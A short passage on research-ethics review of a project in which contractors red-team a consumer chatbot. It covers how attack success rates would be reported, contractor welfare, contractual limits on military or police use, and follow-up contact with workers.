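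Conference reviewers would consider Project C only if the client submitted a paper on it. A release assessment would very likely use the contractors' results, for example by reporting that their attacks succeeded 20% of the time before training and 2% afterwards. Those figures would measure the chatbot's safety but not the burden on the contractors.

The client could also address contractors' objections without giving its name, by promising that their work would train a consumer chatbot and not a military or police system, and putting that limit in its contract with the vendor. For a later review, the vendor would need to keep the contractors' contact details, with their permission, so that the panel could ask how they were six months after the work ended.
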